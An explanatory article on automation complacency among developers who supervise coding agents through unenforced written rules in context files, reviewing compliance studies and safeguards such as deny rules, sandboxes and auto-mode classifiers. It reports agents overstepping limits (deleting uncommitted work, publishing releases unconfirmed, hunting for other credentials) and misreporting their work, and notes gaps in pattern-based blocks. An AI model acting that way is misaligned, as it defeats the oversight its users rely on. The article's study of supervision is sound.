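# Automation complacency in people who supervise coding agents with written guardrails

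## What written guardrails are and what a supervisor is asked to do

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. It may now matter in software development, where programmers hand work to coding agents. These are AI systems that plan a programming task, edit files and run commands with little step-by-step direction. Examples include Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. An agent's supervisor is the person responsible for its work, whether they watch it live, approve its actions one at a time or only read the finished code.

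Developers can write rules for a coding agent in a context file, a text file of project instructions with a name such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Many of the rules are harmless conventions about indentation or test commands. Others are written guardrails, rules stated in words to limit what the agent does, such as "never delete production data" (the live data that a company's customers depend on). They look like safeguards, but usually nothing enforces them, and a supervisor who forgets this may stop checking for the actions they forbid. It is hard to establish whether supervisors do relax in this way, and the answer depends partly on how the rule reaches the agent.

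### The agent loop

A coding agent is a language model surrounded by ordinary software, which Anthropic calls the harness in its guide to how Claude Code works. The model only produces text, and the harness does everything else.

Bolin (2026) describes the cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness combines the user's request with other text into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action, such as running a shell command. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. To fix failing tests, an agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. One request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

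A rule can act at two points in this loop. Text in the prompt can influence what the model proposes, and software can refuse to run the proposal. A context file is prompt text, so it can influence a proposal but can't stop it from running.

### How a context file reaches the model

In Codex, the prompt is a list of messages, each with a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. Bolin explains that Codex puts the project's instructions in a message with the user role, followed by a description of the working folder and then the request itself. InfoQ (2026) lists AGENTS.md among these inputs. A project instruction such as "never delete production data" therefore has the same priority as a request such as "please clean up the old accounts".

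Anthropic likewise describes Claude Code's CLAUDE.md files as "context, not enforced configuration" in its documentation page on memory. The harness delivers their content as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic warns that there is "no guarantee of strict compliance", especially where instructions are vague or conflict. According to Cursor's *Rules*, Cursor places rules at the start of the model's context. Its team dashboard has a checkbox labelled "Enforce this rule", but this only prevents team members from switching the rule off. The model can still depart from the text, and Cursor advises that such guidance should not be a team's only security control.

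The model generates its next output from everything in the prompt, including the rule, the request, the files it has read and the error it has just hit. The rule makes some actions more likely and others less likely, but no part of the software checks the output against it, as a firewall checks traffic against its rules. This explains Anthropic's advice on writing these files. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per file because longer files reduce adherence, prefers "use 2-space indentation" to "format code properly", and warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between contradictory rules.

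A written rule also has to reach the agent. It doesn't always, but a supervisor who opens the file sees the same reassuring text either way. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it. A private CLAUDE.local.md counts too, so a developer who adds one to a project that relies on AGENTS.md loses the shared rules in their own sessions. A CLAUDE.md in a subfolder loads only once the agent opens or edits a file there, so a rule kept beside the database code may be absent when the agent runs a database command from somewhere else. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex joins its files from the project root downwards and by default stops adding them at a combined 32 KiB. Lengthy general instructions can therefore leave no room for a specific rule deeper in the tree. In Cursor, some rules enter the prompt only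 when the agent judges them relevant, and others only when the user mentions them by name. Cursor's own sample rule for database migrations, which forbids changing a column's type in place, is of the second kind.

### One rule in several forms

A table in Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists command blocking under settings and "data handling and compliance reminders" under CLAUDE.md. "Never delete production data" could go in either row, depending on whether its author wants a block or a reminder. People who write this rule probably want a block. The rule can be expressed in several ways, which leave the supervisor with very different jobs.

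The simplest written guardrail is a line in the context file, such as one forbidding deletions. If the model proposes a deletion anyway, and no other safeguard is in place, the command runs. Claude Code can do anything the user could do from the command line, and its undo feature covers files but not databases, as Anthropic notes. The internal incident log described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes attempted migrations against a production database. The model can also break the rule unintentionally by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy, and the rule does not protect against that mistake. The supervisor therefore has to watch every command and know which database each one touches.

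An approval prompt is a request that the supervisor allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. In Manual mode, Claude Code shows one before most file edits, shell commands and network requests, and a developer can also write an "ask" rule that forces the prompt for chosen commands. If the model ignores a written rule against deleting data, the prompt shows the supervisor the command, a short description and a choice of answers. The software enforces the pause but leaves the decision to the supervisor, who sometimes has little to judge by. Unlike a command containing "DELETE FROM customers", "python scripts/cleanup.py" doesn't show whether it deletes data, so the supervisor must open the script to find out what it would do and where. The supervisor can also stop the prompts for a shell command by choosing "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule that lasts into future sessions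 in the same repository, according to Anthropic's guide to permissions.

A classifier can take the supervisor's place at that pause. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions before they run. Anthropic has made this the default mode for terminal and VS Code sessions, so new users no longer see a prompt at every step. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. The classifier checks the proposed action against more than twenty rules about what to block, including irreversible destruction, and considers whether the user authorised it. If it blocks a deletion, the agent receives a refusal and an instruction to find a safer path. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness asks the human.

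Anthropic also lists CLAUDE.md among the places where developers can set rules for the classifier. A rule written there may then influence both the coding agent and the classifier, which is better than influencing only one, but both models weigh it as text. In an early test, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The supervisor has to catch these misses without a refusal or prompt to draw attention to them. Anthropic still tells users not to treat auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations, so users have to identify those operations themselves, even though auto mode rarely pauses to show them.

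Deny rules and hooks replace the model's judgement with a mechanical test. A deny rule is a pattern in the settings, and the harness refuses any command that matches it in every permission mode, except in some personal set-ups where an add-on the user has installed can override the refusal. A hook is a script written by the developer that the harness runs before a tool call and that can refuse the call. If the model ignores the written rule and proposes a command that the pattern covers, the harness refuses the command and the data is unaffected.

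The developer has to turn a rule like "Never delete production data" into a list of commands to block, and that list can miss other ways of doing the same thing. Anthropic gives the example of a rule against "git push", which does not match "git -C . push", and warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program it names. A rule against a database client would likewise miss a Python script that opens its own connection. The supervisor can stop watching for the listed commands but still has to think about what the list misses.

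Limits enforced by the operating system are less sensitive to wording. A lecture at UT Austin distinguishes rules about when an agent must ask from limits on what it can touch, which hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. Codex's sandbox is one such limit. By default, it confines the agent roughly to its workspace and turns network access off, according to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* recommends using Codex's configuration and command rules for enforceable boundaries, and AGENTS.md for behaviour and style. But the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Bolin points out that tools from MCP servers, the add-on programs that connect an agent to outside services, have to enforce their own guardrails. The sandbox therefore doesn't restrict what an agent does to the database through such a server.

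The strongest form of the rule is to connect the agent through a database account that lacks permission to delete rows or drop tables. If the agent tries to delete anyway, the database returns an error, however the command is written. The supervisor can then reasonably stop checking commands for deletions, but still has to consider other risks, mostly before the session starts. The account may still have permission to overwrite data, and an update that blanks every row destroys data without deleting anything. The agent may also be able to find another credential. Anthropic describes an agent that met an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Finally, the agent may write a migration that deletes data, which a colleague merges and the deployment system later runs with its own broader permissions. Limits on the agent's session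 can't prevent that, so someone reading the code or a later check would have to catch it.

### Four terms for what goes wrong

Because the definition of automation complacency refers to actual reliability, a supervisor who checks little is not necessarily complacent. If the agent's account lacks permission to delete, ignoring possible deletions is a sensible use of the supervisor's time. Another supervisor may behave the same way because CLAUDE.md forbids deletions, even though the agent has an administrator's password. That supervisor is relying on an unenforced safeguard, which works only if the model follows it.

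Automation bias is giving an automated system's output more weight than other available evidence. Suppose an agent reports that a migration preserved all records, and the developer believes the report even after seeing that the database has 40,000 fewer rows than before. This differs from failing to check, because the developer did look at the evidence.

Researchers also sort the resulting mistakes by what the person did. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, the classifier passes a cleanup script without comment, and the developer overlooks the production address in the script's second line. In a commission error, the person acts on wrong output or advice from the automation, as when the agent wrongly says that a table is unused and the developer approves its removal. Written guardrails seem more likely to contribute to omission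 errors, because a rule against deletion gives a supervisor reason to expect that the agent won't delete anything, but no reason to approve a deletion it proposes.

### Three claims to keep apart

People discussing this subject tend to conflate three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that agents break written rules, that people supervise agents poorly, and that having written rules makes people supervise worse.

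Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, found that agents follow the instructions in context files more often than not, with a sharp split between those they follow consistently and those they essentially never follow. This gives supervisors a reason to check whether agents comply, but the finding is about agents and doesn't show whether supervisors check.

The claim that people supervise poorly is about human attention, and it could be true even in a project with no written rules. In the experiment behind Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers refused a dangerous command 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the classifier. The experiment did not compare people who had a written rule with people who had none.

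To test whether written rules cause supervisors to check less, a study would need to give supervisors the same agent and the same tasks, provide a written rule to only some of them, and count what each group checks. The study should assign the rule at random, because teams that write many rules may be careful in other ways, or may have written them after an accident that also made everyone more watchful. Written rules could even increase checking, since a rule against deleting production data reminds a supervisor what to look for.

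Proof that supervisors check less under a written rule would not settle whether the rule did harm, because the rule may also make the agent attempt fewer forbidden actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts a forbidden deletion in 4 out of 1,000 sessions and the supervisor catches 80% of the attempts, so 0.8 deletions get through on average. If a written rule halves the attempts to 2 but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 20%, 1.6 get through, twice as many as before. If the catch rate slips only to 70%, 0.6 get through and the rule is worth having.

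## How often coding agents follow written rules

Measurements from 2026 of agents' compliance with written rules range from 0% to about 90%. Agents differ, but much of the spread comes from which rules the researchers counted, in which commits or sessions, and whether they included things the agent would have done without being told.

### Turning instructions into tests

Voria and colleagues studied real projects rather than staged tasks. They matched 621 distinct versions of context files with 6,541 commits (saved sets of code changes) that Copilot, Claude Code or Codex made in 268 public repositories while those versions were in effect. They then used a small language model to extract 14,902 candidate instructions from the files.

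The researchers could test only a minority of these instructions. They kept an instruction if it was explicit (the file states it directly), actionable (it names something an agent can do) and observable (the changed files show whether the agent did it). Each remaining instruction needed its own script, because two naming rules may require opposite things. A code-writing model produced ten candidate scripts per instruction and ten pairs of invented commits, each pair containing one commit that obeyed the instruction and one that broke it. For a rule that method names must use camelCase, a script would check the names in the changed files and return pass or fail. The researchers accepted a script if it judged at least two pairs correctly and another of the ten scripts succeeded on at least 60% of the same pairs.

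The researchers ran each accepted script only on commits that changed the relevant type of file, because 62.3% of these scripts returned a pass when they had nothing relevant to examine. For example, a script that checks Python names could pass a commit that changes only a configuration file. About half of the instructions with a script had no relevant commit to check.

| Stage | Instructions left | Of these, about security |
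|---|---|---|
| Extracted from the files | 14,902 | – |
| Explicit | 10,324 | – |
| Also actionable | 8,726 | 118 |
| Also observable | 6,552 | 99 |
| With an accepted script | 4,123 | 48 |
| With at least one relevant commit | 2,053 | 18 |

One author inspected 94 of the accepted scripts by hand and judged that 67 (71.3%) tested what the instruction asked for. The most common fault was treating an example in the context file, such as a particular filename, as a requirement. A script with that fault fails agents that complied, while a script that passes by default also passes agents that broke the rule. Voria and colleagues describe their count of broken rules as a minimum, but they also say they can't tell how the two errors balance out. It therefore seems safer to assume that the count could be too high or too low.

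### Always or never

Compliance averaged 59.8% across the 2,053 instructions, but few were close to that average. Agents followed 1,116 (54.4%) in every relevant commit, 766 (37.3%) in none, and 171 (8.3%) in some but not all.

Small samples exaggerate the split. The median instruction had three relevant commits, and 540 instructions had just one, so they could only score 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other. Chance doesn't explain this pattern, because if an agent followed a rule half the time, independently from one commit to the next, five commits would all have the same result in only about 6% of cases. The method may explain some of it, because the scripts read whole files rather than only the lines the agent changed. An old violation could therefore count against the agent every time it edited that file.

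The mean compliance rate was 66.0% for Copilot's commits, 52.2% for Claude Code's and 51.2% for Codex's. These figures give only a rough comparison, because the projects gave each agent different instructions.

For written guardrails, the more serious limitation is that this study, the most detailed on compliance, covers almost none of the rules a supervisor would most like to rely on. Half of the 2,053 instructions concerned implementation details such as naming, and most of the rest concerned documentation and testing. Only 18 were about security, too few to generalize from their mean compliance of 58.6%. One reason is that developers write few such rules. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified 3.0% of 25,532 rules from 679 rule files as safety rules. The other reason is that a commit records changes to code but not the agent's other actions. The changed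 files don't show whether the agent obeyed "run the linter" (a program that checks code style) or "never delete production data".

### Checking some rules and trusting the rest

The split between always and never matters when a supervisor checks a few rules and trusts the agent to follow the rest. Suppose a project has ten rules, and the supervisor checks three against recent commits and finds that the agent followed all three. If each rule independently had a 37.3% chance of being one that the agent never follows, the seven unchecked rules would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.627^7) of including at least one such rule. The three successful checks don't lower this chance, because under independence, knowing that the agent follows one rule doesn't help predict whether it follows another.

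The rules are probably not independent, though. Rules in the same file share an agent, a codebase and usually an author, and they can fail together, for instance because the file never loaded. Such clustering lowers the figure. In the extreme case, an agent never follows any rule in 37.3% of files and follows every rule at least sometimes in the rest. The chance that the seven include a never-followed rule is then 37.3% before any check, and zero after one check finds that a rule was followed. Contradictory rules raise the figure, since an agent that obeys one has to break the other.

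Voria and colleagues conclude that spot checks are a poor substitute for systematic verification. That is right if failures are scattered across projects, but the value of a spot check depends heavily on how failures cluster within a file, and they give no figures on this. The 37.3% figure is also an average over mostly stylistic rules, so applying it to ten guardrails would be a mistake.

### Obedience and coincidence

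An agent can comply with a rule that didn't change its behavior. For example, a rule to use the project's existing test framework will have a high compliance rate if the agent would have used that framework anyway. Voria and colleagues never observed the same agent without the rule, so their results can't show whether the rule had an effect.

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tried to separate following a rule from doing what the agent would have done anyway. To identify rules that go against the default, they ran tasks with a rule withheld and used their own judgement where that evidence had gaps. They then gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules spread over places such as the system prompt, project files and tool descriptions. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of all applicable rules, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of those that went against their defaults.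 Every model did worse on the latter, by 5.8 points on average. Because those rules make up just over half of the total, the gap between them and the remaining rules is larger, at about 12 points.

The exact levels are uncertain because a language model took part in 86.8% of the verdicts, and a different judge tested on a small sample agreed with the original only 62.1% of the time. The gap looks more reliable because it appeared for all 12 models, and was larger, when ordinary code alone decided the verdict.

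Even with a compliance rate of 85.9%, the best model would break about three rules in a session where 20 apply. Supervisors also can't infer compliance from working code. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored eight models on 217 tasks against 7,098 checklist items and found a systematic gap between solving the task and following the rules.

### Rules that tell an agent to stop

The lowest figures come from rules that open-source projects have written to control AI-generated contributions. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, took 106 issues from 49 repositories whose rules banned AI-generated contributions, required contributors to disclose the use of AI, required certain checks, or reserved a particular step for a human. Without mentioning the rules, they asked four agents to fix the issues and prepare a contribution.

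In 118 valid runs on projects that banned AI work, no agent declined to contribute. No agent left a step reserved for humans to a human, but each agent had only nine or ten runs of this test, and zero in nine is consistent with a true compliance rate as high as a third. The agents more often followed rules that added a step. They disclosed their involvement in 17% to 40% of runs and ran the required checks in 4% (GPT-5.3-Codex) to 92% (GPT-5.5).

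The agents had rarely read the rules. In 347 unaided runs where the relevant rule was outside the files that load automatically, they opened the policy file 12 times. The 92% therefore mostly measures GPT-5.5's habits rather than its obedience. Huang and colleagues set out to address the same problem in *Harness-IF*.

Agents rarely obeyed a project's ban even when the researchers copied it word for word into AGENTS.md. GPT-5.5 declined to contribute in 3 of 30 runs, and the other agents never declined. The researchers also told agents, after they had finished, exactly which clause they had broken. When asked in this way to withdraw a banned contribution, agents did so in 13 of 117 runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. When asked to run checks they had skipped, they did so in 58 of 62 runs. The claim in the paper's summary that agents never refuse under any condition is slightly stronger than these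 counts support.

In the *Harness-IF* results, agents broke rules that forbade something or set a maximum 20.8% of the time, slightly less often than rules that required something or set a minimum (23.8%). Bans on AI contributions are probably harder to follow than most prohibitions because the agent has to abandon the job its user gave it, whereas most prohibitions leave the job intact. "Never delete production data" normally leaves the job intact too. It comes closer to a contribution ban when deletion is the obvious way to finish the task, as when a user asks the agent to clean up old accounts, and that is also when the supervisor most needs the rule to hold.

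### The same rule in different words

Rewording a rule without changing its meaning can also affect how often agents follow it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the end of the context files for 86 tasks. The rule required the agent to put the comment "# @tracked" under the opening line of every Python function it added or modified. They worded the rule in four ways and ran each task three times per wording, with four combinations of harness and model. They counted a session as compliant only if every added or modified function had the comment.

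| Harness and model | Direct order | Order with a reason | "If you add or modify…" | "Never add or modify… without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

With Sonnet 5, compliance ranged from 17.3% to 71.6% depending on the rule's wording. The conditional version did worse than both the direct order and the order with a reason in all three combinations where wording made a significant difference. The two open-weight models mostly failed to follow the rule with any wording, but they ran only in qwen-code, so the harness may be the cause. If a team shares one AGENTS.md among several agents, a rule in it may therefore work for one colleague's agent and have almost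 no effect on another's.

The low scores in the last column may not generalize to other guardrails that begin with "never", which developers often write. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence in each style, and the one in this column uses a double negative to state a requirement rather than forbid a type of action.

They borrowed the marker comment from *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026), which tested four features of how these files are laid out. They say McMillan found that compliance did not change with the file's length, the rule's position, the file's structure or the presence of conflicting rules. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's advice to keep files short because longer ones reduce adherence. The advice may still hold for other rules, since adding a marker comment is mechanical and easier than applying a rule that needs judgement.

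### Better results without obedience

Some studies of context files measure whether the agent's code works, so their results are not evidence of compliance. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code different rule files on 58 bug-fixing tasks that it solved only some of the time. It solved 50.0% with no rules, and 63.8% with either rules chosen by experts or files drawn at random from other projects. If irrelevant rules help as much as relevant ones, the improvement can't come from the agent following the rules. The researchers suggest that any set of instructions prompts the model to work more carefully.

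Even the improvement is uncertain, because none of the seven rule sets individually differed significantly from the no-rule condition. In a second experiment that averaged three runs per task, the agent solved 60.3% of tasks with no rules, within the range of 56.9% to 63.8% that the seven rule sets had produced. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex in which the way context was supplied made no measurable difference to correctness.

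*Guardrails Beat Guidance* takes its title from a smaller test in which the researchers removed 18 rules one at a time. The three whose removal hurt performance were all prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", and the four whose removal helped were all positive instructions, such as "follow code style". Removing the other eleven made little difference. Only one of the individual effects was statistically significant, and the pattern disappears with a stricter threshold for what counts as an effect. The test suite also checks only whether the patch fixed the bug, so an agent could break the rule against refactoring unrelated code and still pass.

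A guardrail may also never be broken because the event it guards against never happens. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a language model reads an agent's logs and proposes guards against the failures it finds. They built a simple board game, offered five models a guard against a type of illegal move that could not occur, and showed them only legal games. When some games contained a repeated square, which broke no rule, the models switched on the guard in 15 of 60 runs and cited violations that had not taken place. They never switched it on when no square was repeated. One model accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, so this is not a general rate.

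Telling the model that the list of rules was complete stopped the invention, as did removing the prompt's suggestion that there were failures to fix. But when guards accumulated over four rounds and were never removed, the useless guard entered 11 of 60 trials even with a neutral prompt. These guards were switches in a toy game, not lines in a context file, and the experiment doesn't measure compliance. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that a long list of guardrails is a record of past failures, or that a rule works because it hasn't been broken.

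### Violations that developers noticed

The largest body of evidence from ordinary use comes from developers' complaints. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 logged sessions for episodes in which a developer visibly corrected an agent or objected to its work. A language model extracted the episodes, and a second pass discarded those without support in the log, leaving 16,118. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38.33% of these episodes.

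The 38.33% is a share of complaints, not of rules, so its similarity to the 37.3% of rules that agents never followed in the commit study is a coincidence. It doesn't measure how many rules the agents obeyed, and the constraints include instructions that developers typed during the session as well as those in context files. The share can also rise while agents improve, as it did between February 2025 and April 2026, when episodes became rarer per developer message but constraint violations made up more of them. Similarly, violations were 49.49% of episodes in command-line tools and 32.26% in code editors, but the command-line sessions had fewer than half as many episodes per message.

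Most episodes only wasted the developer's time and reduced their trust. Tang and colleagues found 11 episodes with hard-to-reverse damage to a system. In most of these, the agent had crossed an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do, for example by publishing a release without confirmation or deleting uncommitted work. Agents misreported their work in 22.58% of episodes. More than a quarter of those also involved a broken constraint, and the agent typically claimed to have met a condition it had not met.

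These logs can't show how many violations went unnoticed. An episode is in the data only if the developer saw the problem and objected in the chat. A developer who trusted the rules and stopped checking would therefore produce a log with few complaints, much like the log of a developer whose agent obeyed every rule.

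## Why a supervisor may check less when rules exist

A supervisor can come to trust a coding agent through experience or because of a written rule. After the agent has run four hundred commands without harm, the supervisor might only glance at the next one. If CLAUDE.md forbids deleting production data, the supervisor might expect no deletions, even on the first day with a new agent. The older theories of automation complacency come largely from aviation and process control, and they mostly concern trust built through experience. Written guardrails raise the question of how much a rule alone can lead a supervisor to trust an agent.

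### Trust that grows with success

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where designers had automated what they could and left operators to monitor the result. She argued that people can't do this job well. Vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She added that operators stop monitoring automatic controls effectively once the controls have worked acceptably for a long time. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge noted that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

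Bainbridge also doubted that an operator could check in real time whether a computer was following its rules, because the computer makes decisions faster and takes more into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents, which produce intermediate steps faster than a user can meaningfully review them.

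On this account, a written rule reduces checking only indirectly, by making violations rarer. The supervisor then has less to notice and becomes less attentive. A rule that has no effect on the agent leaves the supervisor's experience, and therefore the amount of checking, unchanged.

This kind of complacency doesn't seem to require any belief about safeguards. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation of an operator, built from networks of simple connected units. The simulation reproduced the basic decline in monitoring and the effect of variation in the automation's reliability. Complacency doesn't take much success either. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, recounts a near miss on a British railway in 2015. A track team had walked back from a work site without incident while trains were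 running, and assumed they could safely do it again after lunch, although one uneventful walk is almost no evidence about the risk.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and explains complacency mainly in terms of attention. It finds that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A developer who writes code in one window while an agent works in another has to divide attention in this way. The developer may check the agent less because the code needs more attention, without having decided that the agent is safe. A written rule should therefore reduce checking most when the supervisor is busy, because it makes the agent seem the safer task to neglect. It should have less effect on someone who is only watching one agent.

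Grier et al. (2003) cite studies in which people found vigilance tasks mentally demanding as well as tedious, and Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance is impossible. Supervisors would therefore miss some things with or without written rules.

### Trust that comes from a statement

People sometimes do less because others share the job, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. This can cancel the benefit of a second check. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 20% of errors. Two such reviewers working independently would miss only 4%, but if each relaxes and misses 50%, together they would miss 25%.

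A supervisor who relaxes because a classifier reviews the agent's actions still has some cover, but a rule in a context file adds no second check. With only the rule in place, a supervisor who relaxes as if a colleague were also looking would go from missing 20% to missing 50%, and nobody would catch the additional misses. If this is the mechanism, it depends on the supervisor believing that something else is checking, so telling them plainly that nothing enforces the rule should remove the effect.

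In risk compensation, people who feel protected may take bigger risks, as well as or instead of paying less attention. Gemma Innes-Jones of LR Scandpower, in a 2012 paper summarised by Aerossurance, gives the example of people working at height who play down the danger because they have fall protection. A developer who has written a good set of guardrails might inspect each command as carefully as before but give the agent production credentials, let it run overnight, or start four more agents. Counting inspections per command would not reveal this change. Enforced safeguards can have the same effect, but the extra risk may be reasonable when a safeguard such as a sandbox does limit the damage. A developer who takes extra risks because of a written rule may be relying on protection that doesn't exist.

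Finally, a supervisor may habitually treat a document as proof of the protection it describes. Bainbridge pointed out that operating procedures can't cover every possibility, so the operator also has to monitor the procedures and fill in the gaps. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend her idea of irony, a solution that makes the problem larger, to procedures and training. Procedures also fail when people bypass them. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* gives the example of cloud computing, where cheap resources can lead to less dependable systems when developers bypass company procedures.

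A document can quickly stop matching the situation it describes. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch identified 71 incidents in 2015 in which trains could have struck track workers. In more than half, according to figures quoted by Aerossurance, site conditions had changed from those assumed in the planned safe system of work. The plans were therefore often out of date, but the figures don't show that having a plan made anyone less careful.

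The closest parallels with AI are in the studies that Mitchell and colleagues review. Some users took citations as a sign that an answer was accurate, and experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A plan at least comes from the agent and concerns the current task, whereas a context file may be a year old and the agent may not have loaded it. If people do treat the file as proof of how the agent will behave, a longer and more polished file should reduce checking even if the agent never receives it. The file should also reassure people who never watch the agent, such as a manager who reads it before approving the agent's use.

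### When inspecting pays

Innes-Jones describes an operator who weighs the lower workload of monitoring less against the risk that the automation will fail. A simple model makes this exact. Let q be the supervisor's believed chance that an action violates a rule, d the chance that an inspection catches the violation in time, L the loss if it goes through, and c the cost of inspecting. Inspecting pays when

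q × d × L > c

Suppose, with invented but plausible values, that an inspection takes one minute and catches half of violations, and that a violation that gets through takes 240 minutes to repair. Inspecting saves time on average if q, the probability that an action is a violation, is above 1 / (0.5 × 240), or about 0.83%. A supervisor who believes that 2% of actions are violations should therefore inspect, but should stop if a written rule lowers that estimate to 0.2%. Stopping is a mistake if the true rate is still above 0.83%.

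| True rate of violations | Average cost per action if inspected | Average cost per action if not |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.4 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 1% | 2.2 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 0.2% | 1.24 minutes | 0.48 minutes |

If the rule has no effect on the agent and the true rate stays at 2%, a supervisor who trusts the rule and skips the inspection loses 1.4 minutes per action. If the rule does lower the rate to 0.2%, skipping the inspection is correct and saves time.

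In the middle row, where the true rate is 1%, a supervisor who stops inspecting is complacent, because inspecting would still save more time than it takes. But the resulting loss of 2.4 minutes is smaller than the 3.4 minutes the same supervisor lost before the rule existed, including time spent on inspections. With these numbers, the project is better off with the rule whenever it brings the true rate below about 1.4%, even if the supervisor never inspects again.

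The threshold also depends on how much damage a violation would do. If a violation would take ten minutes to repair, inspecting is worthwhile only when the chance of one is above 20%. If it would destroy a 40-hour week of work, the threshold falls to 0.083%, so even a supervisor who fully believes the 0.2% should keep inspecting actions that could do that much damage. Regardless of how the agent behaves, a supervisor who stops all inspection because of a written rule is making a mistake by their own estimate.

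The other two quantities can change too. If the mental effort that Grier et al. describe makes an inspection feel like two minutes' work, the threshold doubles to 1.67%. A rule can also make inspections more effective by specifying what to look for. If d rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the threshold falls to 0.52%, so a rule that lowers the supervisor's estimate of q can also make inspection worthwhile at lower values of q. Bainbridge's argument, however, implies a lower d, because people are bad at noticing rare events. If a tired supervisor catches only one violation in ten, inspecting isn't worthwhile until q passes 4.2%. Having software block the action is then more useful than telling the supervisor to try harder.

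Alberdi et al. (2009) would probably consider this account too simple. They argue that what looks like complacency often results from complex decision making under uncertainty, and that how people use a computer's help varies with the details of each case, their own skills and the tool's design. A developer's q varies from command to command. Almost anyone will look at "DELETE FROM customers", whatever CLAUDE.md contains, but they may not check "python scripts/cleanup.py". If written rules reduce checking, they probably do so mainly for commands that look harmless.

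In the model, experience and a statement can also affect q very differently. Suppose the supervisor's initial belief of 2% carries the same weight as having seen one violation in 50 actions. After n more actions with no visible violation, the belief falls to 1 / (50 + n). It reaches the 0.83% threshold after 70 actions, but reaches 0.2% only after 450.

This kind of experience can mislead. If the true violation rate is 2% and inspections catch half of violations, a supervisor who inspects every action and counts missed violations as clean has about a 50% chance of seeing no violation in 70 actions. The chance of seeing none in 450 is about 1%. A chance run of clean inspections can easily persuade a supervisor to stop inspecting, but it will rarely produce as much confidence as one line in CLAUDE.md can produce immediately. After inspections stop, the supervisor learns of violations only if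 the damage comes to light by itself.

### Complacent compared with what?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that experimenters had mostly inferred complacency from missed failures. A person with several things to watch will miss some failures even when dividing their attention in the best possible way. Bagheri and Jamieson explain in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* that complacency means looking too seldom, so showing it requires first specifying how often the person should have looked. Without that benchmark, the explanation is circular, because the missed fault is itself the evidence for the complacency that is supposed to explain it.

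Moray and Inagaki, quoted by Aerossurance, also objected on moral grounds that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator, when the fault may lie in the system's design. The railway investigators classified "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of track-worker accidents and incidents going back to 2005, but Aerossurance says this may sometimes have been just a convenient label.

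Both objections apply to coding agents. If a developer reads "never delete production data" and believes the chance of a deletion is 0.2%, it is sensible for them to stop checking. If that belief is wrong, it may be partly because the tool describes unenforced safeguards as confidently as enforced ones. A developer misled in this way is complacent by the definition used so far, but not necessarily careless.

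One reply is to calculate the benchmark, as Bagheri and Jamieson did for a flight simulator in which people had three equally important tasks: steering, managing fuel, and watching engine gauges that an automatic system usually corrected. For each task, they estimated how much worse performance gets as a person looks at it less often, scoring it from 0 (perfect) to 1 (everything missed). They then calculated the division of attention that gave the lowest total score across the three tasks. It had people look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, and this interval hardly changed whether the automation corrected 87.5% of malfunctions or 56.25%.

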